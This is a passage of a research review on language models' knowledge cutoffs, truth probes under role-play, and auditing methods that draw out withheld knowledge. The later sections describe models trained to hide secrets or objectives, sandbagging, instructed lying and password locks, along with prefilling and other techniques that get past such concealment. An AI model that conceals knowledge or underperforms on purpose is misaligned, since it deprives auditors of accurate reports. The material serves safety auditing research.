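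They suspect that free reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff, which the model then uses. The reasoning models still did well, perhaps because a model trained to reason at length is better at noticing and discarding such facts than GPT-4o is when told to think aloud. In gpt-oss-120b, which is trained to reason, the same instruction hardly mattered (61.6% without it and 61.2% with it).

Scores also depend heavily on how researchers select and pose the questions. With the original cutoff prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the indirect questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain much of the difference.

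They also made a test from 900 historical events since the 13th century. Each question gave a cutoff up to nine years before an event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied the event 72.0% of the time with the plain cutoff prompt and 89.5% with both additions. But "no" was always the right answer, so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. Mixing in events from before the cutoff would show whether the prompt restricts the model's knowledge or just makes it answer no.

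### What gives the scholar away

The scholar can pass a direct test and still draw on later knowledge when he explains the tides. When asked about Newton, he says he has never heard of him. Then he says the water rises because of the Moon's "gravitational pull," a phrase from physics that didn't exist yet. This is the TikTok problem, and a careful editor could fix it by replacing the phrase.

The questions the simulated scholar raises are harder to fix. A learned person in 1600 knew that the tides followed the Moon, and might have wondered whether its light, warmth or some hidden influence moved the sea. A simulated scholar may instead wonder how quickly the Moon's pull weakens with distance. Someone in 1600 could have used every word of that question, but it would occur mainly to a person who already thinks of a force that acts across space. None of the tests above covers this, because the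 researchers always supplied the questions.

Later knowledge can also determine the scholar's conclusion. The scholar may set out several theories of the period fairly and then settle on attraction by the Moon, because the model knows which theory won. Galileo had much the same evidence and attributed the tides to the motion of the Earth. As in the Olympics question, the fact never appears in the answer but determines it. You could detect this by asking the model to write many such scholars and counting how many choose the correct theory. If nearly all of them do, the model is probably drawing on later knowledge.

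Adding "you know nothing of Newton" to the prompt might keep his name out of the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues' results on forbidden concepts suggest that the model would still represent him.

### Simulated survey respondents

Companies and social scientists now use models in place of survey respondents, but models that know too much make poor substitutes. A survey of how many people fall for a scam or misunderstand a pension needs respondents who can make the same mistakes as real people.

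More information about each person helps only a little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person. Across 164 outcomes, the model's answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real person's, compared with 0.15 when it was given only 14 demographic facts. They found five distortions in the model's answers, including excessive rationality. In *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026), a model used people's own texts to predict which quiz questions they would get right. It was correct 54% of the time, while always guessing the more common result would have been correct 64% of the time.

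Newer or larger models don't reliably fix this. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Nano simulated computer users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning in GPT-5 didn't help.

Respondents who are too alike can also exaggerate the result of an experiment. Researchers often report the difference between two groups as

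$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{s},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the groups' average answers and $s$ is the standard deviation within a group. Suppose that the averages differ by 2 points and people within each group typically vary by 10. Then $d$ is 0.2, a small effect. If simulated people vary by only 2 points, the same difference gives $d = 1$, a large one. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) found this kind of distortion in three frontier models, whose average error in $d$ ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, against 0.80 for a smaller open model. It attributes the lack of variation to post-training, though its purpose is to present a rival model built for such simulations.

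A practical remedy is to ask real people too. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, argues that simulated subjects should add to a human sample rather than replace it. The human answers show how far off the simulated ones are, including on questions where ignorance matters most.

### Forecasting tests on past events

Forecasters often test a method on past events because the results are already in. With a language model, the results may be in the training data as well. Suppose that knowledge of the outcome leaks into a share $\lambda$ of the answers, that leaked answers are always right, and that the model's true forecasting accuracy is $a$. The test will then measure

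$$\lambda + (1 - \lambda)a.$$

If $a$ is 55%, leaks in 20% of the answers raise measured accuracy to 64%, and leaks in 80% raise it to 91%.

A cutoff prompt lowers $\lambda$, but the 82.5% success rate on direct questions is the wrong measure of how much. A forecasting question is more like the Olympics question, where the model has to set aside the outcome and everything that led to it. The success rate there was about 19% for models without special training in reasoning, and still well below 100% for the others.

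A model could also overcorrect. If it has learned that the Games took place in 2021 and recognizes that it should answer without that knowledge, it can avoid 2021 for that reason. A test that counts any changed answer as a success would mistake this for forgetting, even though the answer still depends on the outcome the model was supposed to ignore. A forecasting test would underestimate the model's ability.

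Questions about events that went as expected would help to distinguish a model that reasons without later knowledge from one that avoids whatever it remembers. With the cutoff in 2018, the first should still correctly expect the Paris Games in 2024, while the second would give some other year. A safer way to measure forecasting skill is to ask about events that happened after the model's training data ends, though researchers may have to wait for the results.

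## Does a role change what the model represents as true?

A model playing the scholar of 1600 can deny having heard of Newton and still use his physics. Its internal activity might therefore contain a record of the facts that stays the same whatever the character claims. Researchers look for this record with *truth probes*, which are trained to tell true statements from false ones. The record seems to stay the same in some roles, but in others a previously reliable probe begins to score false claims as true.

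### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs statements of known truth through the model and records the residual stream $h$ at one layer and one token. A standard statistical method (logistic regression) then finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ for which the score

$$\phi(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The researcher then freezes $w$ and $b$ and applies them to new activity.

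In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They balanced the questions so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often, since otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting the word "yes". They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers and read its activity at the answer, so the probe could score even answers that the model would never have chosen.

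Their *margin score* compares the factual answer $a_q^+$ with the non-factual answer $a_q^-$ and adds up the differences:

$$M = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a_q^+) - \phi(q, a_q^-)\right].$$

Suppose the probe gives "no" a score of 3 on the vacuum question and "yes" a score of −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. Raising or lowering both scores by the same amount has no effect, because the margin depends only on the difference between them.

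### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers, then showed it two reversed answers as examples. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so it mostly followed the instruction. The margin also became negative, as did the margin of a similar probe for ethical and unethical answers.

The probe had probably learned to detect which answer Gemma was supposed to give, and it is unlikely that Gemma now believed sound could cross a vacuum. Post-training rewards true answers, so in ordinary conversation the answer Gemma is supposed to give is nearly always the true one.

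To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probes' training set, labelled with the real facts. A probe could fit both versions only by finding a direction that still tracked the facts when the model reversed its answers. They used these more robust probes in the main experiments.

### Conversations, arguments and stories

In those experiments, they replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After each, they tested Gemma on general facts, facts about the model's identity, and claims central to the conversation. The table shows how often Gemma gave the answer they had labelled factual.

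| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe results followed the same pattern. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies to nearly the same user messages about consciousness. The "factual" labels for the consciousness questions are open to argument, because whether a language model has experiences is disputed. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and their margin also became negative.

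The change could also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one argued that they were conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose part Gemma was playing. In another test, the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back toward the facts but didn't fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a lower margin doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost access to the facts.

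Stories changed the margin far less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the conversation gives it a part to play than when the text is openly fiction. However, a model questioned after telling a story is probably also answering as the Assistant again, whereas in the chakra conversation it is still playing its role.

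The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, which was too close to chance for the longer tests.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried activation steering. They found a direction in the model's activations, just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes", and pushed the model along it. On the chakra questions, this made "yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the push had the same effect with or without a prior conversation.

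A steering vector that works in a short test may therefore backfire in a long conversation. But these vectors came from a different token than the truth probes, so the experiment can't show whether the activity the probes measure influences the answer. The researchers also acknowledge that they used few conversations, that they didn't find the mechanism behind the change, and that asking a test question might itself change the role.

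### Belief or role?

The inverted margin has two plausible readings. On the *belief reading*, the model treats the false claims as facts for the rest of the conversation. On the *role reading*, the probe detects which answer is correct for the character who is speaking, and the model still represents the facts unchanged elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role reading, partly because the margin swung back and forth during the argument.

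The weights stay fixed throughout the conversation, so it can't have erased anything from them. The readings differ on whether the model still retrieves the facts while in the role.

A strongly negative margin is a little reassuring, because the margin would be close to zero if the model no longer distinguished factual answers from non-factual ones. The two kinds of answer remain distinct, but the probe has them the wrong way round. However, the false answers about chakras are also the ones that fit the conversation, so the model might be separating answers by whether they fit rather than by whether they are true.

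Retraining the probe on opposite day doesn't rule out the role interpretation either. It trained the probe to ignore a rule that reverses every answer, but a character who believes in chakras reverses only some of them. A direction could stay stable under the opposite-day rule and still change with the character's beliefs.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Earlier work on a simpler conflict shows that a model can retain a fact while stating something else. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave small models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. It was more likely to give the real capital when the country appeared often in its training data.

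Yu and colleagues found one attention head that pushed the model toward the real capital. When they multiplied that head's value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the city in the prompt 86% of the time and the real capital only 4% of the time. Strengthening the head raised the share of real capitals only to 50%. The head promoted words related to geography, and the same change didn't work on facts about other subjects, so the head was evidently not a general switch between memory and context.

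Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, came closer to finding one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it. By swapping activity between the two versions, they found that layers 12 to 16 settled which source the model would use, while the answer from the prompt mostly appeared after layer 24. They then looked for a single direction $u$ in layer 16, with length 1, that carried this choice. To set the choice by hand, they removed the instruction and replaced the part of the residual stream along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$:

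$$\tilde h = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u.$$

With $c = 6$ the model tended to follow the false statement, and with $c = -6$ it tended to answer from memory. A test item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both settings. A version fine-tuned for the task got 83% right this way, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The ordinary chat model, which was not trained on the task, got 73%.

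Changing one number can therefore bring back "Paris" or "Warsaw" even with the same false sentence in the prompt, so the false context hadn't made the fact unavailable. The role reading would predict the same for chakras, but a single false sentence influences the model much less than a long conversation in which the model itself has argued for the claim. The direction also worked best when the model could copy the answer directly from the prompt.

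Later studies suggest a more complicated mechanism. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues (2025) with the ParaConflict benchmark, in which heads that favoured memory and heads that favoured context could swap functions when the conflict changed slightly. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) replaces the single direction with two dimensions, because an explanation can draw on the prompt and on memory at once. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) finds it unlikely that one dedicated circuit resolves all contradictions between facts that a model learned in training.

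Context can also disturb recall without contradicting anything. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that models given a passage before a question did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Lampinen and colleagues' generic questions control for this. Gemma still answered 95% of them correctly after a long conversation about something else, so distraction alone can't explain the results on chakras.

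### Darwin and the aether

The most direct test of the two readings gives a model a character with known false beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five invented people typical of their eras. For each character, they wrote false claims the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and false claims on the same topics the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so truth alone can't explain a difference between them.

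A detailed system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time a judge model checked. The truth probe, trained on 1,600 plain statements, still scored the aether and similar claims close to the other falsehoods. The scores shifted slightly in the character's favour for all 15 characters, but not nearly enough to move the claims to the true side.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model would act on the claims. They wrote a claim into the model's own reply, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table compares three ways of training the model further. Probe scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

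| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer replies in the character's voice, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, as in the insecure-code experiments. The emergently misaligned models were tested on different claims, and the rise in their probe score is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable.

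Models that had only a prompt defended the character's false beliefs even less often than models trained on 300 answers. The trained models defended claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time 65% of the time, so they weren't just backing down out of habit. They also often withdrew a false claim, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, while still speaking as the character. This suggests that the models were maintaining a voice more than a set of beliefs.

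Two differences may explain why the probe barely moved here but flipped for Gemma. A system prompt describes a character, whereas in the chakra conversation the model asserted the disputed claims over several turns. Also, one probe was trained on plain statements and the other on yes/no answers, where the right answer for the role may matter more. Whether the statement is in the user's turn or the model's probably matters little, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results both ways. Running both probes on the same conversation would help explain the disagreement.

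Another weakness is that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and aether is more plausible than most falsehoods. But probe scores did predict behaviour to some extent. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

### From the fact to the answer

If a model still represents the facts when it states something false, the switch from true to false should happen somewhere between its layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for this switch by instructing Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about whether a statement was true. For each instruction, they calculated a truth direction at every layer by taking the difference between the average activity for true statements and the average for false ones.

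In the early layers where true and false statements first formed separate groups, the two directions were nearly parallel. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the later layers. The same thing happened with 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. It also happened when the prompt told the model to agree with a user who was wrong, and when the model played a salesperson with a reason to exaggerate.

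The late reversal is expected because the main analysis included only cases where the model followed the instruction. Given a true statement, a model told to be honest was about to write "True" and one told to lie was about to write "False", so any layer that represents the coming answer should reverse. The early agreement is more informative because it suggests that the model identified true statements in the same way under both instructions before it prepared a lie.

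A similar rotation occurred in a task that involved no lying. When the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, the left–right direction rotated between layers. That rotation doesn't suggest that the model now represented the object in a different place. By contrast, when the model gave wrong answers because it didn't know the facts, true and false statements were less clearly separated to begin with. A false answer given in a role therefore seems to differ internally from an honest mistake.

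Yang and colleagues also copied activity from lying runs into honest ones. Copying the activity of a handful of attention heads in the middle layers both shifted the answers and rotated the truth direction, while copying that of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers caution that the rotation and the lie may share a cause, without one producing the other.

Lampinen and colleagues didn't find an early stage of this kind. In their conversations, the margin was already inverted in the first layers where the probe worked reliably, a little over a third of the way through the model. This counts somewhat against the role interpretation, although they probed the answer token after a long conversation, while Yang and colleagues used a single explicit instruction.

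### The Assistant behind the character

A role might leave another kind of record intact, namely the model's representation of itself as an AI assistant. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for it with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a large set of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_i = 0.$$

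Each direction and its amount $f_i$ form a *feature*. Unlike a truth probe, which needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to find, a sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so researchers then have to work out what each feature does. Danilov and colleagues did this by strengthening and weakening features and having a judge model describe how the text changed.

One study compared Gemma 3 4B in three settings: answering as the Assistant, playing one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. A feature typical of the Assistant, which made the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. Another, which made characters describe themselves as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. Most features typical of the Assistant were almost entirely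 inactive in stories. The model seems to build the characters it plays on top of the Assistant, but not the people in its stories.

Another group of features distinguished *detached* generation, in which the Assistant talks about a character or performs it from the outside, from *immersed* generation, in which the model writes as the character. One of these features was active in 4% of samples from the Assistant, 45% from the teacher, and nearly all from the other characters and the stories. Suppressing it made the model simplify the character and often start with a preamble in the Assistant's voice. The feature was sometimes active without any role, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%), and the Assistant's replies could then become theatrical.

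This fits the role reading, since a model that plays a dog while an "I am artificial" feature is active hasn't fully replaced one identity with the other. But Danilov and colleagues tested no factual claims, and a feature's label only summarizes what happens when someone amplifies it. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and found the main pattern again in Llama 3.1 8B. Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the truth margin at 4 billion parameters, so the Assistant's features might be weaker in a larger model whose margin flips.

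Immersion can't fully explain the inverted margin either, because immersion was just as strong in stories, which hardly moved the margin in Gemma 27B. Perhaps immersion ends with the story, and the model returns to the Assistant role at the next question.

### Telling the readings apart

When a prompt sets the role, current evidence better supports the view that the model plays the role without changing what it represents as true. Models give up a character's false beliefs under mild pressure and rarely reason from them, and their early layers can represent the facts in the usual way while they lie. The question is still open for long conversations like the one about chakras, because nobody has run these tests on them.

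A useful experiment would train a truth probe on many characters, with equal numbers of true claims that the character accepts, true claims it rejects, false claims it accepts and false claims it rejects. The probe then couldn't succeed by detecting what the character would say. Sturgeon and colleagues found that, in their data, the direction for what a character would accept was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth, so the two can be separated at least in that setting. If the new probe gave a positive margin after the chakra conversation, the inversion in the original probe would be an effect of the role. A negative margin would support the belief reading, though the probe might instead have failed because the kind of conversation was unfamiliar.

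A researcher could also test this through the model's behaviour, without a probe. After the chakra conversation, the researcher could ask the model to plan a first-aid course. The request wouldn't mention chakras or invite the model to drop the role. If the model had come to treat the chakra claims as facts, it should include them in the plan and defend them if a colleague objected. If it planned an ordinary course in the same mystical voice, the conversation would have changed how it spoke, but it would still be using its medical knowledge.

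## Can a change of frame draw out knowledge that a model withholds?

In the role-play experiments, the prompt led the model to state something false, and anyone could undo this by deleting the prompt. Training can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. An auditor, someone who checks a model for hidden knowledge or behaviour, then has no instruction to delete and may not know that the model is withholding anything. A different frame sometimes draws the knowledge out, but it can also lead the model to invent an answer that looks just like withheld knowledge.

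### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what a camera will record. Some futures are disastrous but look fine on camera, for instance because someone has tampered with it. To predict the footage well, the model may have to work out the tampering, although the footage never shows it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

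The usual example is a diamond in a guarded room. A thief takes it and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two ways a model could answer if asked whether the diamond is still there. A *direct translator* reports what the model has inferred about the room, so it answers no. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so it answers yes.

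Trainers can reward only the answers they can judge. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers when the camera footage is accurate, and misleading footage fools the trainers too. Training on their judgements therefore doesn't favour the direct translator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a simple search for any mapping between the model's picture of the world and a person's may produce the human simulator instead.

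According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach is to ask the model what it thinks. Asking it to be honest doesn't solve the problem, because the model learned what counts as honest from answers that people judged honest. A human simulator could meet the request by giving the answer a person would consider honest, which is still yes.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better training methods and received 197 proposals. One was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the situation changes only slightly. Suppose the thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. A direct translator would answer much the same about the last two attempts, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". But the model might store its knowledge as something like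 sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

This research can be useful without solving the hardest version of the problem. In his talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that success in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows, would achieve much of what is needed for safe deployment. The experiments below study such cases. The researchers know the secret, so they can check whether a method finds it.

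### Why an answer may be missing

A missing answer doesn't establish that a model is hiding something. It has at least four possible causes, which respond differently to a new frame and to a little further training:

| Cause | Effect of a better frame | Effect of brief training |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is absent | Guesses at best | Guesses, unless the training supplies the fact |
| The frame suggests the wrong speaker | Often brings the answer out | Probably brings it out too |
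| Training taught the model to conceal it | Works if the concealment depends on the frame | Often brings it out |
| The ability needs further training | Little or none | May bring it out or teach it |

Concealment is easy to confuse with an ordinary failure of recall. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, Gemma never named the maker of the Volvo B58, although nobody had trained it to hide the fact.

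*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it, which helps with boundary cases. A model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't itself provide the ability, so it could tell the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

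Under this definition, nobody can easily show that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might always exist. The definition also excludes abilities that appear only after further training, although a user who can fine-tune the model could still exploit them.

### Models with a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

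- The *Taboo* models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it.
- The *side-constraint* model received an extra instruction in coded form, such as to reply in Polish, and followed it without revealing what it was.
- The *user-gender* models gave advice that suited a woman, or in another version a man, but denied knowing the user's gender.

The training text never stated the secrets of the Taboo and user-gender models, so these models had to infer them. All three kinds of model had evidently learned their secrets, because on tasks that required the secret, they did about as well as the original model did with the secret in its prompt.

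The auditor was a smaller language model. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and whatever information a technique had extracted. It had one guess at the word or the gender, but five at the coded instruction, with only the best one counted, so success rates in the different settings aren't directly comparable. Random guessing would also identify the gender half the time.

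Some techniques changed only the user's message, by trying to trick the model or by filling the prompt with dialogues in which other assistants gave away secrets. *Prefilling* supplied the beginning of the model's reply, so the model had to continue a sentence that led up to the secret. A related technique had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Cywiński and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the model's activity, hoping to disrupt the concealment more than the knowledge.

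Other techniques read the model's activity without altering it. One converted the activity in a middle layer into a list of likely next words. Another used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of network that Danilov and colleagues used to look for the Assistant behind a character.

When the prompt demanded the secret, prefilling and writing as the user each raised the auditor's success rate above 90% in the side-constraint and user-gender settings. Noise helped little. The dialogues about other assistants also helped little, perhaps because too few of them fit in the prompts. Reading the model's internal activity helped in the same two settings, but less than prefilling. A model that is about to refuse may not need to retrieve its secret, so the secret may not appear in that activity.

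Almost no technique got the Taboo models to reveal their secret word. Their training had strongly suppressed that word in English, which hindered any technique that needed the model to write it. Prefilling and user sampling succeeded notably more often when combined with a request for the word in another language, because the training had taught the models to avoid the word itself more than to hide its meaning.

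An early draft of the study found much better results for reading the activity of the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the models' training data, which was so narrow that the models represented their secret almost all the time. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed most of the advantage. Secrets that researchers implant can therefore be much easier to find than secrets that arise in ordinary training.

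### Writing the user's side of the conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The software normally has the model write only after the assistant's marker. Someone who controls the raw text can end it inside the user's turn instead, and the model will then continue the user's message.

Cywiński and colleagues credit this idea to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. They hypothesized that training ties secrecy mainly to the Assistant. Under this hypothesis, every persona shares the weights that hold the knowledge, but only the Assistant has learned to deny it.

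If the conditioning account is right, having the model write the user's side of the conversation should draw out the answer only if a user could plausibly know it. Cywiński and colleagues set up an exchange in which the user seemed about to guess correctly.

Post-training can also affect what a model writes outside the Assistant's turn, though. In the coin-toss experiment of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote for the user. Concealment could spread to the user's turn in the same way, and sampling that turn would then fail to draw out the withheld knowledge.

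The technique did fail on models that nobody had built for the purpose. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that it made two Qwen3 models less honest than using no technique. The smaller model wrote a few words as the user and stopped. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then answered it with the usual censored content, even when the message began by contradicting the Assistant. It apparently drifted back to the Assistant's role after writing a sentence or so as the user.

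### Passwords as frames

Greenblatt and colleagues built models in which a single frame controls an ability. They trained a capable model on two kinds of example:

$$\text{answer to imitate} = \begin{cases} \text{a strong model's answer} & \text{if the prompt contains the password,} \\ \text{a weak model's answer} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An auditor without the password sees only the weak answers. Guessing the password is hopeless, so Greenblatt and colleagues asked how much further training would unlock the ability. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, maths, criticising code and MMLU.

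On tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one example, so it must have had the ability already. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information about what to do than a page of working. Training on one group of subjects also recovered performance on others, even when each group had its own password.

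Without good examples to imitate, the researchers could still train the model by rewarding correct answers, but this worked only if the model sometimes produced one. A model locked to imitate a very poor mathematician rarely answered correctly, and training by reward achieved much less. An auditor would face the same problem with an ability that no human expert can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a password is a simple switch and that hidden abilities could depend on context in more complicated ways. In a toy experiment, small networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards.

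#### A newer comparison

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. They used Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some had an ordinary password lock. In others, the lock came from *circuit breaking*, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. The table gives accuracy after each method, without the password:

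| Method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

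Changing the prompt worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on both password-locked models, which seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues' findings. The number of examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few correct answers, while Greenblatt's team had needed hundreds for MMLU. Greenblatt's team had also trained their MMLU model to give weak answers even after a worked example, so prompts containing worked examples were less likely to unlock it.

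The method in the last row selects attention heads by comparing their activity in honest and sandbagging conditions. Heads with similar activity form groups, and sandbagging weakened the links within these groups in all four models the researchers examined. They then trained small adjustments to the heads that had lost the most links. Switching those heads off also recovered some ability, and it reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was trying to answer correctly.

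Most of these tests used models whose prompt told them to do badly. An auditor could delete that instruction, so such a model is only a stand-in for one that sandbags unprompted. The tests do show that changing the frame can have erratic effects. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU from 27.3% to 73.0%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24.3% to 15.6%.

A score well below chance can reveal knowledge. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 6.5% when told to do badly, whereas random guessing would score about 25%. Unless the model often failed to give a valid answer, it must have recognised many of the right answers in order to avoid them.

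*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags because of its own reasoning or goals it developed in training. In that study, several methods for reading internal activity looked promising only after the game, when the auditors already knew the answers. With ten models and one team of auditors, the study couldn't estimate how often any method would succeed.

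### Censored models

Casademunt and colleagues tested models that already withhold information instead of using artificial secrets. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer some of these questions correctly, so the models contain at least some of the knowledge.

The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 90 of them for the main test. For each question, they took facts that recurred across 20 answers from GPT-4.1 mini and had another model verify them, which produced more than 1,500 facts in all. They counted how many of these facts Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned or contradicted.

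Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects worked especially well. It raised the share of facts that the smaller model stated correctly from 26% to 73%, measured across ten pooled answers to each question. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so it couldn't have supplied the facts.

Putting 16 earlier questions and truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, but truthfulness wasn't the main reason, since ordinary chat exchanges had much of the same effect. The model's censorship training may apply mostly to the start of a conversation and have less effect once the context is full of other material. Fine-tuning on general instructions helped too, so some of the gain from honesty training may come from disrupting the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

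Another successful method removed the chat format. The researchers gave the model a plain document that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one and stopped where the unbiased one was about to speak. The model continued as the unbiased AI. It often produced false statements too, but attributed them to the censored AI. This method is close to an identity prompt, except that the character isn't the Assistant. In contrast, the ordinary user's turn gave the model no speaker likely to know the facts.

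Worked examples and the plain document also made three much larger models (DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B) more truthful. Without help, all three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions. No method eliminated false answers in any model.

### Choosing a method

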